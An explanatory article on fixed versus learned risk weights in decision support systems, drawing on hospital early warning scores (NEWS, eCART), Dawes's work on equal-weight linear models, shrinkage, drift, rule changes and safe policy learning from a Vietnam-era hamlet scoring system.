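# Fixed and learned risk weights in AI decision support when rules change or are disputed

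## Risk weights and the ways rules can change

A decision support system is software that scores, ranks or recommends options for a person who makes the decision. Such a system has to weigh harms against other considerations, such as a missed illness against a false alarm in a hospital, or civilian harm against military advantage in planning an attack. Risk weights are the numbers that set how much each consideration counts. People can set them by hand and keep them fixed, or a computer can estimate them from records of past outcomes or people's choices. Which method works better depends a good deal on what changes after the system goes into use.

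### One alarm, two thresholds

The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) alerts hospital ward staff to patients who may be getting worse. The Royal College of Physicians, a British professional body for doctors, launched it in 2012 and revised it as NEWS2 in 2017. Nurses record breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. Each reading scores 0 to 3 points, with more points for readings further from normal, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more. The College's chart *The NEWS scoring system* (2017) gives 2 points for 22 breaths a minute, 2 for a pulse of 115 and 1 for a temperature of 38.5°C. A patient with those readings and otherwise normal ones scores 5, which is the threshold for an urgent response in the companion chart, *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017). At a score of 7, the response must include staff with critical care skills.

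A hospital could set its alarm at either number, and the choice has large effects. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) applied the original NEWS to 362,926 admissions at seven American hospital campuses. In 16,693 of them, the patient moved from a ward to intensive care or died on the ward. The first two rows below are the study's counts, and the other two are calculated by subtraction.

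| | Alarm at 5 | Alarm at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions with an alarm | 115,301 | 51,491 |
| Deteriorations caught | 14,055 | 11,238 |
| Deteriorations missed | 2,638 | 5,455 |
| False alarms | 101,246 | 40,253 |

Lowering the threshold from 7 to 5 catches 2,817 more deteriorations and adds 60,993 false alarms, about 22 for each extra catch. These counts come from past records, so a "catch" means only that the score crossed the threshold before the event. A patient who never deteriorated because staff treated them in time counts as a false alarm.

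The points for a fast pulse are predictive weights. They represent how strongly a reading predicts deterioration, and hospital records can show that they are wrong. The threshold depends on a value weight, which represents how bad a missed deterioration is compared with a needless call and can't be found in patient records.

According to the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), the group that designed NEWS treated how many points to give each physiological disturbance and what total score should trigger escalation as separate questions. The group worried that a trigger that was too sensitive would overwhelm response teams with "alert fatigue", and that one that was too insensitive would mean the teams never responded. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, note that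 a hospital can adjust the number of alerts by moving the threshold, and that hospitals differ in their priorities and constraints. Two hospitals could therefore agree on the points but choose different thresholds.

### Expected loss

Decision theory joins the two kinds of weight in one quantity. The expected loss of an action is the sum, over all the outcomes that might occur, of each outcome's probability times the cost of having taken that action if it does occur:

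expected loss of action *a* = Σ (probability of outcome *o*) × (cost of *a* when *o* occurs)

The best action is the one with the smallest expected loss. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a choice between acting and holding back. If *p* is the probability of the event, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) times the loss from a false alarm for acting, and *p* times the loss from a miss for holding back.

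Suppose a patient has a 10% risk of deteriorating, a false alarm has a loss of 1, and a miss has a loss of 5. Calling the team has an expected loss of 0.9 and waiting has one of 0.5, so the system should recommend waiting. If the loss for a miss is 20 instead, the expected loss of waiting rises to 2.0 and the system should recommend calling, although the patient has not changed. If the predicted risk then falls to 3%, calling has an expected loss of 0.97 and waiting has one of 0.6, so the system should recommend waiting again. The threshold for calling is the risk at which the two expected losses are equal, and it depends only on the ratio of the loss for a miss to the loss for a false alarm.

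The same arithmetic can compare alarm thresholds for the whole ward. If a miss counts 10 times as much as a false alarm, a threshold of 5 gives a total loss of 127,626 units in the Edelson data and a threshold of 7 gives 94,803, so 7 is better. If a miss counts 50 times as much, the totals are 233,146 for 5 and 313,003 for 7, so 5 is better.

A risk estimate can't support a recommendation unless the costs are also known. Yamin and colleagues tested small language models on this point. They took complete decision problems and replaced one of the two costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The correct response was to give the probability, name the missing cost and decline to choose.

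### Four places a weight can sit

Everyone can see the weights in a points table. A nurse can add up a NEWS2 score by hand, and a committee can change a number by printing a new chart. A threshold is also a weight that everyone can see. Points tables are old. *FasterRisk* (2022), a paper on building them by computer, traces them back at least to the criminologist Burgess, whose parole score gave each prisoner between 0 and 21 points.

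When a model is fitted to outcomes, its predictive weights are no longer visible to users. Edelson and colleagues compared NEWS with other scores, including eCART, a machine learning model made of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Training on patient records determined how much each measurement counts, but the researchers had to choose the cut-off for sounding the alarm. They used the eCART score whose sensitivity (the share of deteriorations it flags) came closest to that of a NEWS score of 5. The learned model's trade-off between missed deteriorations and false alarms was therefore based on the threshold of a points table.

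Value weights are also hidden in a learned policy, which is a trained mapping from a situation straight to an action. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* (Adiyeke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained on records of 34,186 operations to recommend doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Every 15 minutes it picks one of 25 dose combinations. The researchers set the value weights by hand in the reward that the policy was trained to maximise. The reward was +15 if the patient had no acute kidney injury within three days and −15 otherwise, with a penalty of 1.75 for a state of low blood pressure. The finished system outputs a dose, so an anaesthetist who disagrees with the 1.75 penalty cannot adjust it. When the researchers tried a different reward that favoured stable blood pressure, the recommended doses resembled the physicians' choices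 less, and higher scores under that reward were associated with more kidney injury, so they kept the original.

With a language model, the weight can be stated in a plain-language instruction. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave 18 configurations of language models written descriptions of patients. In separate queries, they asked for the probability of an emergency and for a decision on whether the patient needed emergency care. They used both sets of answers to work out which relative weight on missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals best explained each model's decisions. Then they told the models how serious a missed emergency was compared with an unnecessary referral, from a hundred times less serious to a hundred times more.

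Most models changed their behaviour in the intended direction, but by different amounts. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratio closely even with minimal reasoning. The two Claude models changed in the right direction but by less than instructed, while GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning and the DeepSeek models with reasoning switched off hardly changed. Controllability is the degree to which changing the weights given to a system changes its behaviour in the intended direction. Testing is needed to show whether editing a number in a prompt has had the intended effect.

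When the instructions gave no risk weight, each model still behaved as if it had one, and this implied weight varied with the model and the amount of reasoning. In the same study, Yamin and colleagues looked at ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that had caught only 48% of clear emergencies in an earlier evaluation, with false alarms in about 10% of the other cases. GPT-5-mini reportedly ran the service. The other models tested caught 94–100% of clear emergencies, with false alarms in 12–28% of the other cases. All the models, including GPT-5-mini, were good at ranking patients by urgency, so the researchers attribute much of the gap to an unstated preference against referral. Some of the gap remains unexplained, because the service caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probability estimates would have allowed at the same false-alarm rate, and the researchers could not rerun the service.

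### Fixed, learned and mixed weighting

Under fixed weighting, people set the weights, tables or thresholds, which stay the same until someone edits them. Under learned weighting, a procedure estimates the weights from data on outcomes or on human choices. The psychologist Dawes (1979) made a related distinction in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. In his "proper" linear models, a statistical method finds the weights that best predict the outcome. In "improper" ones, the weights come from intuition, a decision to count every factor equally, or a model of an expert's own judgments.

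The last source is learning from human choices, which Dawes called bootstrapping. In one experiment he reports, psychology students predicted other students' first-year grades from ten measures. A linear model of each judge's predictions then predicted the real grades better than the judge had. Dawes favoured the explanation that the model keeps the judge's underlying policy but removes the day-to-day inconsistency. The model keeps the policy even if it is a bad one, which matters more when the choices express values and there is no later outcome to check them against.

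Real systems often combine the fixed and learned approaches. The Royal College of Physicians based the NEWS points on an analysis of hospital data, the normal ranges in other scores and group discussion, and then fixed them. Other developers have long fitted a statistical model and rounded its coefficients to whole points. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, fit the whole numbers directly to data, within limits that the user sets on the form of the score. Clinicians can use the resulting table of learned weights just as they would use a committee's points table.

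It therefore helps to ask separately whether each weight is fixed or learned. When a hospital runs eCART with a threshold chosen by its own doctors, the predictive weights are learned and the value weight is fixed. The same is true of a language model instructed to use a stated cost ratio. Without that instruction, the model uses a learned value weight that nobody at the hospital chose.

### Drift, rule changes and disputed rules

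Drift is a change in the cases, or in how factors relate to outcomes, while the rule stays the same. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* gives the standard definitions. In data drift, the distribution of the inputs, P(*x*), changes between two dates, for example when arriving patients are older or have a new disease. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(*y* | *x*), changes, for example when patients who look the same on arrival have different outcomes than before.

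When drift occurs, new cases and their later outcomes can reveal both the problem and the right answer. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017 and ran it on records from the next six years. A second model, trained only to distinguish old visits from new ones, did clearly better than chance, so the patients had changed. The first model's forecast of beds needed was off by an average of 7.4 a day. Regular retraining cut that to between 4 and 4.5. The hospital could check the forecasts by counting admissions, so nobody had to decide what a correct forecast was.

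In a rule change, by contrast, someone with authority changes what counts as the right decision. Under the 2012 version of NEWS, one extreme reading worth 3 points raised the same level of alert as a total score of 5. The 2017 revision ended that equivalence. A patient who takes 25 breaths a minute and is otherwise normal scores 3 under both versions and has the same risk of dying, but the two versions prescribe different responses.

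The new information here is a document, and anyone can read the right answer in it on the day it comes out. But the hospital's past decisions all follow the old rule, so a system trained to imitate them will keep following it. Data also informed the revision. The Royal College of Physicians cites an analysis in which escalating on a single extreme reading raised workload by 40% compared with a trigger at a total score of 5, and raised detection of bad outcomes by 3%. The review group still had to judge whether the extra detection justified the extra work. It decided that it did not, but a group with more staff to call on might have kept the old rule.

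A disputed rule is one on which legitimate parties disagree and no authority has settled the matter. The parties may raise a single objection or several that conflict. Yamin and colleagues point out that the right trade-off in triage depends on who is asking. The staff of an overcrowded city hospital can reasonably want a different trade-off from a parent worried about a child in the middle of the night, or from whoever pays for the care. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) uses triage choices between pairs of patients to probe the values in a model's answers. It argues that such values depend on context, so there can be no single gold standard. In war, the rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage, but it does not specify how much harm a given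 advantage can justify.

Data can settle part of a dispute like this. If one doctor opposes the lower NEWS threshold because they believe each extra catch brings a hundred false alarms, learning that the figure is 22 may end the argument. But if both doctors accept 22 and one still finds it too many, more patient records will not help. A survey could count how many colleagues take each side, but someone would first have to decide whose answers count and whether the majority should bind the rest. Training on everyone's past choices does not avoid the problem either, because it can produce a compromise ratio that none of the parties holds, and it gives the most influence to whoever made the most decisions.

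The three events can also happen together. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) followed an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, through the first wave of COVID-19. The share of patients who set it off each day rose from 9% to 21%, and the total number of alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses reported too many of them. The change in patients was drift. But staff were also stretched, so each unnecessary alert may have done more harm than before, which would be a change in a value weight. The study did not measure the alarm's accuracy, so the alert counts are not enough to separate the two changes. Retraining suits a model that has become inaccurate. If the alarm is still accurate but staff no longer have time to answer it,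 someone with the authority to set a new threshold needs to do so.

### What a builder has to decide

For anyone building or buying such a system, the questions come in roughly this order:

1. Are fixed weights good enough for the task, and what would show that they are not?
2. If they fall short, how can the system learn new weights from outcomes without doing worse than the old rule along the way?
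3. Can people change the value weights after training, without training the system again?
4. Who sets those weights when the people affected disagree?
5. How will anyone notice drift, and which part of the system should then change?
6. When a medical guideline changes, what has to happen before the software follows it?
7. What can such software properly do in military targeting, where the rule may change during a campaign and its central comparison has no agreed number?
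8. Given the answers, which weights should people fix and which should the system learn?

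## Checking whether fixed weights are good enough

A learned model takes data, money and upkeep, so it should first have to beat the simplest alternative, a score whose weights nobody has estimated. Dawes built such a score by standardising each factor, setting its sign so that higher values indicated the outcome, and adding them up. Standardising means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Without this step, an exam score in the hundreds would outweigh a grade average between 3 and 4.

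Dawes gives the example of two applicants to graduate school. One has 750 on the entrance exam and a grade average of 3.3, and the other has 680 and 3.7. Suppose that applicants average 650 on the exam with a standard deviation of 50, and 3.5 in grades with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first applicant is 2 standard deviations above average on the exam and 1 below on grades, for a total of 1.0. The second is 0.6 above on the exam and 1 above on grades, for a total of 1.6, and ranks higher. This method uses no fitted weights, but standardising makes 50 exam points count as much as 0.2 of a grade point.

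### Equal weights against judges and regression

Dawes compared this method with human judges and with regression, the standard statistical technique for finding the weights that minimize squared error in a sample. The figures below are correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the random weights, Dawes and a colleague drew 10,000 sets for each study, making sure only that each weight had the correct sign.

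| Task | Judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Regression, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Illinois grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Illinois grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
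| Values of drawn ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – | .97 |

Equal weights beat the judges in every row. They also beat regression on new cases in three of the four rows that allow the comparison, but that count overstates the evidence because two panels of judges predicted the grades of the same 90 Illinois students. The evidence against unaided judgment is broader. Even random weights did at least as well as the judges, so the gain over the judges came largely from adding up the right factors consistently.

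Experts still had to choose those factors. Dawes describes a study in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and then rated overall severity. The severity ratings had almost no correlation with survival, but a regression on the coded features predicted it. He concluded that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find.

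Leaving out a useful factor can increase a model's error more than weighting it badly. Andreas Graefe gave equal weights to the variables in nine models for forecasting American elections, according to a summary of his that the statistician Andrew Gelman quoted in a blog post. Over the ten elections from 1976 to 2012, this cut the models' errors by 4% on average. An equal-weights model that included all the variables had an error 29% lower than that of the most accurate regression.

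Critics objected that a correlation doesn't reflect how serious different mistakes are. Dawes replied that most social choices mean picking the best few from a list, for which a good ranking is enough. A ranking works for admissions, but a ward alarm also needs a threshold, which depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. His evidence therefore supports crude predictive weights but is little help in judging crude value weights. He describes a dispute over police bullets in Denver that was settled with equal value weights, but they were a compromise, and there was no outcome to test them against.

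### Why the exact weights matter so little

Suppose two committees agree on two factors, X and Y, but disagree about which matters more. One uses X + 2Y and the other 2X + Y. Dawes notes that the two scores still correlate at .80 if the factors are standardised and uncorrelated. He calls this a "flat maximum", meaning that accuracy changes very little as the weights move near their best values.

The figure follows from the covariance of the two scores divided by their variance. If *r* is the correlation between X and Y, the covariance is 4 + 5*r* and each score has a variance of 5 + 4*r*, so

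correlation between the scores = (4 + 5*r*) / (5 + 4*r*)

With *r* = 0 this gives 4/5. A committee that used X + Y would be closer still to either side, at .95.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, estimated how much accuracy is lost by using equal weights. He took *k* uncorrelated factors whose true weights were equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, and set every weight to 0.5. The square of each weight's error is the share of the outcome's variance that the score no longer explains. Wainer put the expected loss at less than *k*/96, but his calculation omits a division by the length of the interval, and the correct figure is *k*/48. With three factors, the true weights would explain about 81% of the variance on average and equal weights about 75%.

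Wainer concluded that prediction very rarely calls for unequal weights. According to *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (de Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues, 2019), Pruzek and Frederick replied in 1978 that equal weights help only in very limited situations. Much of the disagreement depends on how much data the person fitting the weights has.

### Estimation error and the number of cases

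Regression fits chance patterns in a sample along with the real ones. In the Illinois study, fitted weights reached a correlation of .69 on the students used to fit them and .57 on new ones. Equal weights reached .60, and they could not lose accuracy to overfitting because they were not fitted to the data.

De Rooij and colleagues set out a derivation by the psychologist Darlington that shows the trade-off for a single factor. Let β be the true weight and *b* the regression estimate, with variance σ². Multiply the estimate by some number *s* between 0 and 1. The expected squared error is then

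*s*²σ² + (1 − *s*)²β²

The first term is error from the luck of the sample, and the second is error from deliberately shrinking the weight. The best *s* is always below 1, so the plain regression estimate is never the best one available. With *n* cases and a true correlation *r* between factor and outcome, the best value is

*s* = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *r*²)/*r*²)/(*n* − 3))

For a correlation of .3 and 30 cases, *s* is about .73. With 300 cases it rises to .97, and the raw estimate is nearly right. But for a weaker factor, with a correlation of .1, *s* is only .75 even with 300 cases. The amount of data needed therefore depends on how predictable the outcome is.

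Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression may need as many as 15 or 20 observations per factor before its weights beat equal weights on new cases. Two of the studies in his table, both by other researchers, fit this rule. In the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients and 11 test scores (78 patients per score), regression scored .46 and equal weights scored .34. In the Illinois study, which had 90 students and 10 measures (9 students per measure), equal weights scored .60 and regression scored .57.

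The faculty ratings at Oregon fit the rule less well. The study had 111 students and 3 factors, and Dawes fitted the weights on half the students, or about 18 per factor. The rule would predict a near tie, but equal weights won by .48 to .38. With so few students, chance may account for part of the gap. Dawes says the general answer also depends on how predictable the outcome is and how the factors correlate, so the rule is more useful for identifying a clearly inadequate data set than for confirming that one is adequate.

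Later work made the conditions more exact. Davis-Stober (2011), in *A Geometric Analysis of When Fixed Weighting Schemes Will Outperform Ordinary Least* *Squares*, worked out which sets of true weights favour a given fixed scheme over regression, for any sample size, amount of noise and degree of predictability. Lichtenberg and Şimşek (2019), in *Regularization in Directable Environments with Application to Tetris*, compared equal weights with ignoring the factors altogether. For *p* uncorrelated factors on a suitable scale, equal weights have the lower expected error in their estimates when

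*p* × (mean true weight)² > noise variance

The signs of the weights matter a lot because, if half the true weights are positive and half negative, they can average to zero, and equal weights are then worse than using no factors. Someone who knows each factor's direction can reverse the negative ones, which makes the average weight as large as possible and requires no data.

The same researchers ran simulations with 20 factors, all with positive weights, and training sets of 20 to 200 cases. Equal weights did relatively well with the smallest sets and fell behind as the sets grew. The best method overall was a compromise that minimises

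squared prediction error + λ × (sum of squared differences between the weights)

When λ is zero, this is ordinary regression, and as λ grows, the weights converge on one common value. The builder chooses λ by cross-validation, repeatedly holding back some of the cases for testing. Even a builder with a modest data set therefore doesn't have to choose between equal and learned weights, because the weights move away from equality only as far as that improves predictions for the cases held back. De Rooij and colleagues also found that shrinking towards equal weights reduced prediction error when they predicted depressive symptoms from a questionnaire on coping with emotions.

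Tests on real data have favoured simple weights too. In *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, Dana and Dawes (2004) drew samples from large real and synthetic data sets, checked the resulting weights against the full sets, and concluded that simple alternatives were better than regression for social science predictions. *Simple Regression Models* (2017) reports that simple models such as equal weights routinely beat the state-of-the-art regression methods of the time across 60 real data sets.

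### When fixed weights fail

Giving a factor's weight the wrong sign does more damage than choosing its size badly. With three uncorrelated factors that matter equally, a score with one sign reversed correlates at only .33 with the correct score. Some factors have no single correct sign because both extremes are dangerous, as with a very slow or very fast pulse. NEWS handles this by giving points for distance from normal in either direction, which is the kind of recoding Dawes expected experts to do.

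Negatively correlated factors are a bigger problem. The table below applies the formula to the two committees' scores, X + 2Y and 2X + Y, for different correlations between X and Y. The last column gives the share of patient pairs that the two scores would rank in opposite orders, assuming the factors follow a normal distribution.

| Correlation between X and Y | Correlation between the two scores | Pairs ranked in opposite orders |
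|---|---|---|
| .5 | .93 | 12% |
| 0 | .80 | 20% |
| −.5 | .50 | 33% |
| −.8 | 0 | 50% |

When the factors correlate at −.8, one committee's ranking doesn't help predict the other's, because the factors largely cancel when added and what remains depends almost entirely on the weights. Shortlisting can easily produce this pattern. Dawes points out that predictors tend to correlate negatively among admitted students, since someone admitted with poor grades usually had other strengths. Value weights are often applied to similar choices, where the weak options have already been removed and a gain on one criterion means a loss on another. In those cases, the flat maximum gives little assurance that fixed weights are good enough.

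Positive correlations have a milder drawback. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) shows that standardised factors with equal weights still contribute unequally to a score if some correlate more strongly with the rest than others do. If two of three factors correlate at .8 and the third is unrelated to either, the pair accounts for 78% of the score's variance, although it has only two-thirds of the assigned weight. A committee that adds a second measure of the same problem therefore gives that problem more weight, perhaps without meaning to.

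An additive score fails when an interaction reverses a factor's direction. Suppose a drug halves the risk of death in infected patients, from 20% to 10%, and doubles it in everyone else, from 5% to 10%. No single number of points for taking the drug can be right for both groups. Interactions that only strengthen an effect cause less error. In the ellipse study, the experimenters assigned values with a formula made entirely of products of the three factors, and an equally weighted sum of the factors still correlated at .97 with those values.

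Plentiful data also favours fitted weights, as in the psychiatric study, but the data has to resemble what the system will see in use. In *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) analyse a flexible model that learns a straight-line pattern plus some curves and interactions at one hospital and is then used at another. If the mix of patients and the straight-line pattern stay the same, a plain linear model has the smaller squared error whenever the curves and interactions carry over at less than half their original strength.

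If the extra patterns are 40% as strong at the new hospital, for example, the linear model misses that 40%, for a squared error of 0.16, while the flexible model overshoots by 60%, for a squared error of 0.36. At 70% strength, the errors are 0.49 and 0.09, so the flexible model is much more accurate. A test on randomly chosen patients from the first hospital cannot show which case applies, because the extra patterns hold for all of those patients. Lin and colleagues add that using a linear model gives no protection if the straight-line relationship itself changes.

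### Six early warning scores on the same wards

Edelson and colleagues compared how well three points tables and three AI scores predicted deterioration within 24 hours across the same 362,926 admissions. The tables were NEWS, NEWS2 and a related older table, MEWS. The AI scores were eCART, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index, which comes from Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems.

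In the table, discrimination is the chance that a score ranks a reading taken before a deterioration above a reading that was not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Precision is the share of readings above the threshold that were followed by a deterioration within 24 hours. The researchers set each score's lower threshold to match the sensitivity of a NEWS score of 5, and its higher threshold to match the specificity of a NEWS score of 7, both as closely as possible. Specificity is the share of uneventful readings that stay below the threshold. Warning time is the median number of hours from first alert to event, counting a missed event as zero.

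| Score | Discrimination | Precision, lower threshold | Precision, higher threshold | Warning, lower threshold | Warning, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | .895 | 17.3% | 23.3% | 22 h | 11 h |
| NEWS2 | .831 | 8.7% | 15.8% | 28 h | 6 h |
| NEWS | .829 | 9.5% | 19.1% | 31 h | 8 h |
| Rothman Index | .828 | 6.9% | 16.6% | 20 h | 0 h |
| Epic Deterioration Index | .808 | 6.3% | 14.5% | 31 h | 1 h |
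| MEWS | .757 | 8.2% | 16.9% | 26 h | 5 h |

eCART clearly beat NEWS on discrimination and precision. At the lower threshold it would have caught 66 fewer deteriorations than NEWS while raising an alert in 41,540 fewer admissions. At the higher one it would have caught 1,473 more with 4,809 fewer alerts. NEWS had one advantage, a longer warning at the lower threshold, by 31 hours to 22. Part of the price of that earlier warning was a much larger number of false alarms.

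NEWS in turn beat the other two AI scores, though it only tied with the Rothman Index on discrimination. It had a clearer lead over the Rothman Index on precision, and at the higher threshold it detected 67.3% of deteriorations, compared with 47.5% for the Rothman Index. The choice of factors may explain some of this difference. Edelson and colleagues report that extra oxygen is the most heavily weighted factor in eCART. NEWS gives it 2 points, while the Rothman Index leaves it out.

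Expected loss measures how much the differences matter to a hospital. The figures below come from the study's counts of alerts and catches. Each false alarm counts as a loss of 1 unit, and each score uses whichever of its two thresholds gives the smaller total loss.

| Score | A miss costs 10 | A miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| eCART | 73,791 | 194,972 |
| NEWS | 94,803 | 233,146 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 106,289 | 258,186 |
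| Rothman Index | 108,769 | 308,882 |

eCART ranks first and NEWS second, ahead of the other two, under both weightings of misses against false alarms, so hospitals with quite different priorities could agree on that order. At the lower threshold, NEWS would come out ahead of eCART only if a miss counted more than 628 times as much as a false alarm.

The result does not show how much learned weights help, because eCART also uses dozens of extra inputs, including trends over the previous day, and nobody tested a points table with the same information. The researchers calculated eCART and NEWS afterwards from records, whereas the Rothman and Epic scores had run live, where staff could see and act on them. If staff prevented some deteriorations that way, those scores would look worse than they were. Earlier studies at Michigan and Vanderbilt, which defined deterioration differently, appeared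 to put the Epic score ahead of NEWS. AgileMD, the company behind eCART, is among the authors' affiliations.

### eCART in live use

Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, tested the same version of eCART on patients as they arrived. The team overlaps with Edelson's and again lists AgileMD among its affiliations. It trained the model on 901,491 admissions to Illinois hospitals, using 97 input variables, and then ran it on 205,946 new admissions to 21 hospitals in other states. Discrimination was .828 for eCART and .767 for NEWS. Both figures are lower than in the Edelson study, but the gap between them is about the same.

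The results for precision and warning time come from 1.77 million past admissions to the same 21 hospitals. At the lower threshold, 9.0% of eCART's alerts were correct, compared with 5.4% of NEWS's, and sensitivity was similar. NEWS gave 17 hours' warning and eCART gave 16. At the higher threshold, 14.2% of eCART's alerts were correct, compared with 9.9% of NEWS's, and eCART gave 5 hours' warning, compared with 3 for NEWS.

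For 162,335 of the new admissions, the team also recalculated the scores afterwards from the stored records. Discrimination was slightly lower in real time (.817) than in the recalculation (.825). Staff correct and backdate entries, so the stored records are cleaner than the data available in real time. The model also underestimated the risk of patients with the highest scores, which matters if a hospital sets its threshold as a probability. The study did not test whether patients did better. As Churpek and colleagues say, an accurate alert helps only if staff respond with an effective intervention.

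An older version of eCART shows that fitted weights can do worse than a committee's table such as NEWS in a new place, even with plenty of training data. This version used logistic regression, which fits a weighted sum and converts it to a probability. Its developers had trained it on 269,999 admissions, far more than Dawes's rule requires. On the past admissions it barely beat NEWS overall, .775 to .766. It lost badly in one of the three hospital systems, .754 to .808, and did about as well as the new version in the largest.

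### A checklist for the comparison

Someone deciding whether to replace a fixed score can work through these steps:

1. Define the outcome and the time window before looking at any results. The ranking of the Epic score and NEWS may have depended on this choice.
2. Build a fair baseline. Include the score already in use and an equal-weights score with the learned model's own factors, recoded where both extremes are dangerous. Otherwise a gain from better inputs will look like a gain from better weights.
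3. Check the signs and the correlations between factors. Negative correlations mean that the choice of weights will matter a lot.
4. Count the cases per factor. Below about 20, expect equal weights or a compromise such as Lichtenberg and Şimşek's to be hard to beat.
5. Test on a different hospital or a later period as well as on held-back cases from the same records, and report each site separately.
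6. Match the thresholds. At equal sensitivity compare false alarms, and at equal specificity compare catches.
7. Calculate the total loss for every cost ratio that people in the organisation would defend. If the winner changes within that range, someone has to settle the value weight before choosing a model.
8. Compare warning times, and ask staff how many hours they need to act.
9. Run the learned model silently on live data before anyone relies on it, and check its probabilities as well as its ranking.
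10. Keep the fixed score if the learned one does not win on loss at the sites where it will run. If it does win, keep calculating the fixed score alongside it, so that a later decline shows up against something that has not changed.

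## Learning new weights from outcomes without doing worse than the old rule

A hospital can compare two scores as predictors by calculating both from the same old records. Comparing two rules for acting is harder, because the action may have changed the outcome. Suppose a ward calls the response team for every patient who scores 5 or more on NEWS, and never for a patient who scores 4. Its records show how patients who scored 4 fared without the team, but not how they would have fared with it, so the ward can't tell from these records whether a lower threshold would save lives.

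Statisticians call this a lack of overlap. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) explains why the usual methods of learning a better rule from records then fail. Those methods weight each case by one divided by the probability of the decision it received. If doctors had called the team for a random 20% of patients scoring 4, each of those patients would count five times, to represent the whole group. Under the fixed rule, the probability of calling the team for these patients is zero, so the records contain no such cases to weight, and collecting more records under the same rule would not add any.

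The hospital could fill the gap with an experiment, calling the team for a random half of the patients who score 4. If that would be unethical, or the decisions have already been made, the builder has to extrapolate from cases on one side of the threshold to cases on the other. Safe policy learning methods search for a better rule while limiting the chance of doing worse than the old one.

### The Hamlet Evaluation System

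During the Vietnam War, the US military rated the security of each region with the Hamlet Evaluation System, and Air Force commanders used the ratings when choosing where to bomb. Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2024), in *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization*, reanalysed the version that came into use in late 1969. Every quarter, a joint civilian and military agency collected 169 military, political and socioeconomic indicators. The system summarised them as 20 sub-scores from 1 to 5, on subjects such as enemy military activity, economic activity and public health, with lower numbers for worse conditions. It then worked through four steps:

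1. Round each sub-score to a whole number.
2. Combine 18 of them into six scores: enemy military, friendly military, enemy political, government political, social and economic.
3. Combine those six and the two remaining sub-scores into a military, a political and a socioeconomic score.
4. Combine those three into one security score from 1 to 5.

The system combined scores using decision tables, which list an output for every possible set of inputs. For example, inputs of 2 and 3 gave an output of 2. The system used one 25-entry table wherever it combined two scores and one 125-entry table wherever it combined three. The tables contained no explicit weights, but their entries determined how much each input counted.

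Regions with a score of 1 had the highest priority for air strikes, and those with a 5 had the lowest. Commanders also considered other information. In the last quarter of 1969, they targeted 1,024 of the 1,954 regions.

The economists Dell and Querubin (2018) had already studied whether the strikes worked. They compared regions just above and just below the boundary between two security scores. These regions were nearly alike, but those just below were more likely to be bombed. According to Jia and colleagues' summary of the study, the strikes increased insurgent activity and reduced civic engagement. This comparison is informative only near a boundary. To redesign a whole table, an analyst also needs to know what would have happened if a region well inside one score had received a different score.

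### Capping the share of regions made worse off

Jia and colleagues asked whether the military could have improved the tables with data it had at the time. They treated the security scores from late 1969 as the decisions and took the outcomes from January 1970 surveys and records. They separately analysed three yes-or-no outcomes, which covered a region's safety, economy and civic society.

They first estimated how each outcome would have differed if a region had received another score. For this they used Gaussian processes, flexible models which assume that similar regions respond in similar ways and whose estimates become less certain further from the data. The starting assumption was that a different score would make no difference. The model gives a range of plausible effects, from which the researchers calculated two quantities for a region with sub-scores *x* and a possible new security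 score *k*:

- *b*(*x*, *k*) is the expected gain from giving the region score *k* instead of its old score.
- *r*(*x*, *k*) is the probability that score *k* would lead to a worse expected outcome than the old score.

If δ(*x*) is the score that a new set of tables would give, and *n* is the number of regions, the problem is to choose δ to

maximise (1/*n*) Σ *b*(*xᵢ*, δ(*xᵢ*))

subject to (1/*n*) Σ *r*(*xᵢ*, δ(*xᵢ*)) ≤ ε

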